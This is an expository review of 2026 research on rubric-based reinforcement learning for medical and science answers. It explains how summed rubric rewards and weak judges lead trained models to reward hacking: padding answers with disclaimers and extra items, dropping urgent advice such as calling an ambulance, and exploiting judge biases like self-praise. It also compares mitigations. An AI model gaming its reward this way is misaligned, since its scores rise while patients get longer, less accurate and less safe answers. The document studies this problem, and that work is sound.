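Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, show that an answer's distance from the average splits exactly into one part per criterion. Let $s_j$ be criterion $j$'s share of the available points, $v_{ij}$ the verdict on answer $i$, and $\bar v_j$ the fraction of the group that meets the criterion. Then

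$$\text{distance}_i = \sum_j s_j\,(v_{ij} - \bar v_j)$$

If no answer in the group tells the user to call an ambulance, every answer scores zero on that criterion, and training on the question doesn't teach the model to give that advice.

Suppose one answer in eight tells the user to call an ambulance. An answer that doesn't loses only 9.5 × 1/8, or 1.2 points, relative to the average. If it also meets two 5-point courtesy criteria that half the group misses, it gains 2 × 4.8 × 1/2, or 4.8 points. With everything else equal, it scores 3.6 points above the average, so training makes the model more likely to leave out the ambulance. Standard GRPO also applies the same number to every word of an answer, so it can't reward the courtesies and discourage the omission separately.

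### Why the cheapest criteria come first

If the model meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the rubric has no penalties, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = \sum_i s_i\,p_i$$

Each criterion is therefore worth a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a correct decision about how urgent a case is with a reminder to drink water. Both can earn the same points, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model doesn't reliably have, while the reminder is easy to add. The easiest way for the model to raise its expected reward is to include more items like the reminder.

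This argument concerns what the reward favors, and it doesn't prove that training will find the easiest ways to gain points. The researchers checked the incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. On a 100-point scale, naming one more concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, which is no larger than the 1.1-point change from a paraphrase that kept the meaning. If these effects are additive, an answer that drops the key recommendation and names an extra item gains 6.4 points.

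The judge also affects what a criterion pays. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain, $\Delta_i$, as the difference between the average score the judge gives to answers that meet it and to answers that don't. The criterion's real influence is its weight times this gain:

$$w_i\,\Delta_i$$

Suppose a 10-point criterion requires answers to tell the user to call an ambulance. The judge passes 90% of answers that do this and 40% of answers that only say to get help soon. Telling the user to call an ambulance then earns an average of only 5 extra points, the same as meeting a 5-point criterion for courtesy that the judge always scores correctly. Vague wording can therefore reduce the weight that the rubric writer intended a criterion to have.

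Correcting for the gains can make a judge's rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to equalize the gains, the share of answer groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's noise. They also define the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, which would put answer A, which omits the ambulance, above answer B.

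### Higher rubric scores and lower quality

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines how training on rubric scores changes a model's answers. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure. It can happen because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric rewards the wrong things, and the study tests for each separately.

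They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the other used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but had no part in the training. Before training, the two judges compared with the panel's majority as follows:

| Training judge | Subject | Agreed with the panel | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
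|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all verdicts, so they understate how often the judge passes an unmet criterion or fails a met one. In a separate check, the untrained model met about 29% of the medical criteria by weight. If the same share applies here, GPT-4o-mini passed about 15% of the unmet criteria and failed about 23% of the met ones.

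As training went on, a growing share of the new credit from the weak judge was undeserved. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to pass and measured the share that all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar increase when trained with the weak judge.

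The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 of these undeserved passes into three kinds:

| Judge's error | Share | How it could happen with the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for an ambulance and rest, and the answer mentions only rest |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer calls the pain serious, and the judge infers the advice to call |
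| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer says to see a doctor, and the judge accepts that as calling an ambulance |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. All three kinds of error could let an answer through a gate, so training with a gate gives the model a strong incentive to find wording that the judge misreads.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that a judge's bias can cause reward hacking. They added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, it took about 116 training steps to exploit favored words and 478 to exploit self-praise.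 Features that already tended to appear in good answers spread fastest, because training rewarded them along with the good work.

A better judge didn't fix the rubric, though. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. The same panel, without the rubric, preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. It also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

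| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without the rubric still had a prompt that listed the five qualities, with instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. So another prompt might have produced a smaller reversal, but the fall in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

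Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics leave out. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. This is expected from the incentive argument, because a model can add the same disclaimer to almost any answer.

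The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers also contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. As the model met more presence criteria, the number of false claims tended to rise, but the proportion of claims that were false barely changed. A patient who reads the whole answer still reads more false statements.

The same trained model's overall rating fell less on HealthBench questions, from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. But the model wasn't trained on those rubrics, and the judges rating its answers didn't see them, so the smaller decline must come from something else, probably the questions.

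The study has other limits. The researchers ran each main setup only once, relied on language models as judges, and measured correlations between the rubric's content and the model's behavior. They didn't train on a more balanced rubric to see whether the decline went away.

### The same criteria under different rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions, keeping the criteria fixed and changing how they were combined. It measured coverage, which is the ordinary HealthBench score, and appropriateness, which is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

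Training with a weighted sum as the reward raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that the training worked. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

The researchers then tried the other two rules, all-or-nothing groups and a single holistic mark, without rewording any criterion. Their own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short description of what that part of the answer must achieve. Each description ends with a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the whole group's credit if it applies.

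| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
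| ProRubric, graded credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Length alone doesn't explain the loss, because cutting answers by 42% barely helped. Tripling the points for critical criteria and removing the points for formatting and duplicates didn't help either. In a rubric of thirty equal criteria, those changes would raise a critical one from about 3% of the weight to less than 10%, so the other criteria could still easily outweigh it. The result is evidence against modest reweighting, but the experiment didn't test weights so large that the other criteria couldn't make up for failing a critical one.

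The table also doesn't show that strict gates are best. ProRubric did no better with all-or-nothing credit for each group than with a four-level scale, and a holistic score did just as well. Under all the successful rules, no criterion earns points by itself.

Grouping changes the incentive because a criterion's rate now depends on the rest of its group. If the group has share $S$ of the points and its criteria are independent, raising $p_i$ pays at the rate

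$$S \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the group. Suppose the ambulance criterion shares a group worth 25 of 105 points with three courtesies, and the model calls an ambulance 10% of the time but meets each courtesy 80% of the time. The ambulance then pays 8 times as much as a courtesy, compared with twice as much under the sum.

Grouping the criteria does not immediately create a large penalty for omissions. When the researchers repeated their edits with the grouped criteria, naming an extra item no longer raised the score (−0.3 points), but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.2 under ProRubric. Most of the change before training therefore came from no longer rewarding answers for naming extra items. Deleting the advice may have had little effect because the untrained model completes few groups and so has little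 credit to lose.

Putting every criterion into a single group weakens the training signal, as defenders of weighted scoring warn. In 63% to 66% of the sets of eight answers, every answer got the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from those sets. Even so, appropriateness was as high as with several groups of criteria, and the main drawback was lower coverage.

In an example about a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric combines 32 criteria worth 233 points into four groups. This gives emergency advice more weight: its group is worth 59 points, or 25% of the total, whereas a 10-point criterion in the original rubric was worth 4%. But an answer that sends the user to hospital at once can lose the full 25% for the much smaller omission of not telling them to avoid eating and drinking.

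### Missing criteria or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to criteria missing from the rubric, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the criteria into one score. Summing can't be the whole explanation, because grouping the original criteria recovered only 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 10.8.

The strongest evidence for the missing-criteria explanation comes from a further experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which added one criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Under the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as regrouping did. Appropriateness reached 43.1 when the criterion was added to ProRubric, and 44.1 when it was used with a holistic score. The two repairs work better together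 than either does alone, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

The added criterion covers nearly what the physicians' criteria measure, an advantage most missing criteria wouldn't have. The training judge also applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the study's main evaluation judge, reviewed a sample of the training judge's failing verdicts on the untrained model's answers and found 52.0% unwarranted.

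The evidence against summing scores also has a flaw. The researchers gave the judge each group of criteria, told it that all of them must hold, and asked for one verdict, rather than multiplying separate verdicts together. This changed the judge's task as well as the aggregation, and a judge that considers several criteria together may notice problems it would miss when checking them one at a time. Isolating the effect of summing would require collecting the individual verdicts and changing only the formula applied to them.

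Judge error is probably a third cause. A judge from the same family as the training judge passed the trained model's answers on about 45% of the physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them on, up from 27.5% before training. The study used the same training judge in its main comparisons, so it doesn't show how much of the decline a better judge would have prevented.

### Results that limit the case against the sum

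None of the reinforcement learning rewards restored the untrained model's appropriateness. ProRubric got closest, at 53.6, with a strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model, but coverage then rose by only 1.8 points, so the model had learned little. Training the model to imitate a set of good answers reached 66.3, with coverage about the same as ProRubric's. Those answers were the best of six by rubric score, so using a rubric to choose among a few answers seems far less harmful than optimizing against it for hundreds of steps.

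The size of the measured loss depends on which model grades the answers. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 8.2 with the judge from the same model family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, and physicians' agreement with each other was 0.65. That supports using DeepSeek-V4-Pro to compare methods, but no physician graded the trained models' answers. The study also tested only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the hard criteria may be easier for larger models to meet.

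The results also differ by subject. On a separate set of four general criteria, training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The incentive argument doesn't explain the rise in writing, where adding relevant but unrequested material increased the reward by 18.9 points, close to the 22.7 points in medicine. The researchers suggest that models trained on writing may work the extra material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the question open.

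Zhu and colleagues also found that training on the plain weighted sum raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on all seven of their medical and science benchmarks, by five points on average. On one of these, a medical exam called MedQA that uses no rubric, the score rose from 72.0% to 73.8%. Training on a sum can therefore improve more than rubric scores, but an exam with fixed answers doesn't test whether the model buries urgent advice under a page of text.

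### Making credit depend on other criteria

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a softer alternative to gates. They observe that some criteria deserve credit only if another one is met. For example, an answer that never advises calling an ambulance shouldn't earn much for explaining what to tell the dispatcher. They call it false credit propagation when a summed score includes those points anyway.

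Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark these dependencies in advance. Let $q_j$ be the adjusted probability that the answer meets a prerequisite, $p_i$ the judge's score for the dependent criterion, and $\lambda$ the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. The adjusted score is

$$q_i = p_i\,\bigl(q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda\bigr)$$

If a criterion has several prerequisites, the method multiplies its credit by one such factor for each. The default $\lambda$ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion doesn't apply without the prerequisite. If calling an ambulance is a strong prerequisite for the dispatcher advice, and the judge gives a 10% chance that the answer includes calling one, the advice keeps 28% of its credit. A 5-point criterion is then worth 1.4 points.

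A 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 on 500 HealthBench questions when trained with GEAR and 56.7 when trained with the plain sum. Hard gating, which removed all credit when a prerequisite failed, scored only 54.6, probably because noisy verdicts caused it to remove deserved credit. When people had confirmed that the dependency was satisfied, GEAR kept 65% of the credit and hard gating kept 23%.

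This is a warning against putting gates throughout a rubric, but it doesn't test a single gate on an essential criterion. The vetoes in CARE, described earlier, improved training, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* tolerates one partial failure before its gate closes. GEAR also can't make calling an ambulance essential unless other criteria depend on it. In the ambulance rubric, a response that left out the ambulance would still keep all its points for a calm tone and for asking about medicines.

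Writing the prerequisites into the criteria produces part of GEAR's gain. When Lv and colleagues did this and kept the plain sum, the average over three benchmarks and two models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. They acknowledge that their method can't restore a criterion that the rubric omits. Their benchmarks also reward meeting rubric criteria, so the gains reflect coverage more than appropriateness. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether they were medically correct.

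### Changing which criteria count

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the formula but removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. This is meant to stop a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion from raising the reward every time.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results. In ordinary medical training with an 8-billion-parameter model, the model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the score from Claude averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with dropout that removed half the criteria. In science, the averages were 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it.

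Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The peaks were almost the same with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would have done about as well. Finding the peak normally takes a strong judge, which in this study cost about twenty times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In their four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

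Both ways of choosing a stopping point depend on rubric scores, so they may miss damage that the rubric doesn't measure. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of training on the weighted sum. A developer who waited for the rubric score to peak would probably have stopped much too late.

Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. It did worse than changing nothing, with a late average of 27.0%. They suggest the method concentrates the reward on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

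Dropout doesn't make an essential criterion harder to outweigh either. Each criterion has the same chance of removal, so on average, advice to call an ambulance keeps the same value relative to courtesies. Yang and colleagues' analysis shows that dropout adds the most noise when an answer's advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. For example, if an answer beats the others only because it advises calling an ambulance, and half the criteria are removed, it gets no credit for that advice about half the time. A developer could always keep the essential criterion and randomly drop only other criteria, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that.
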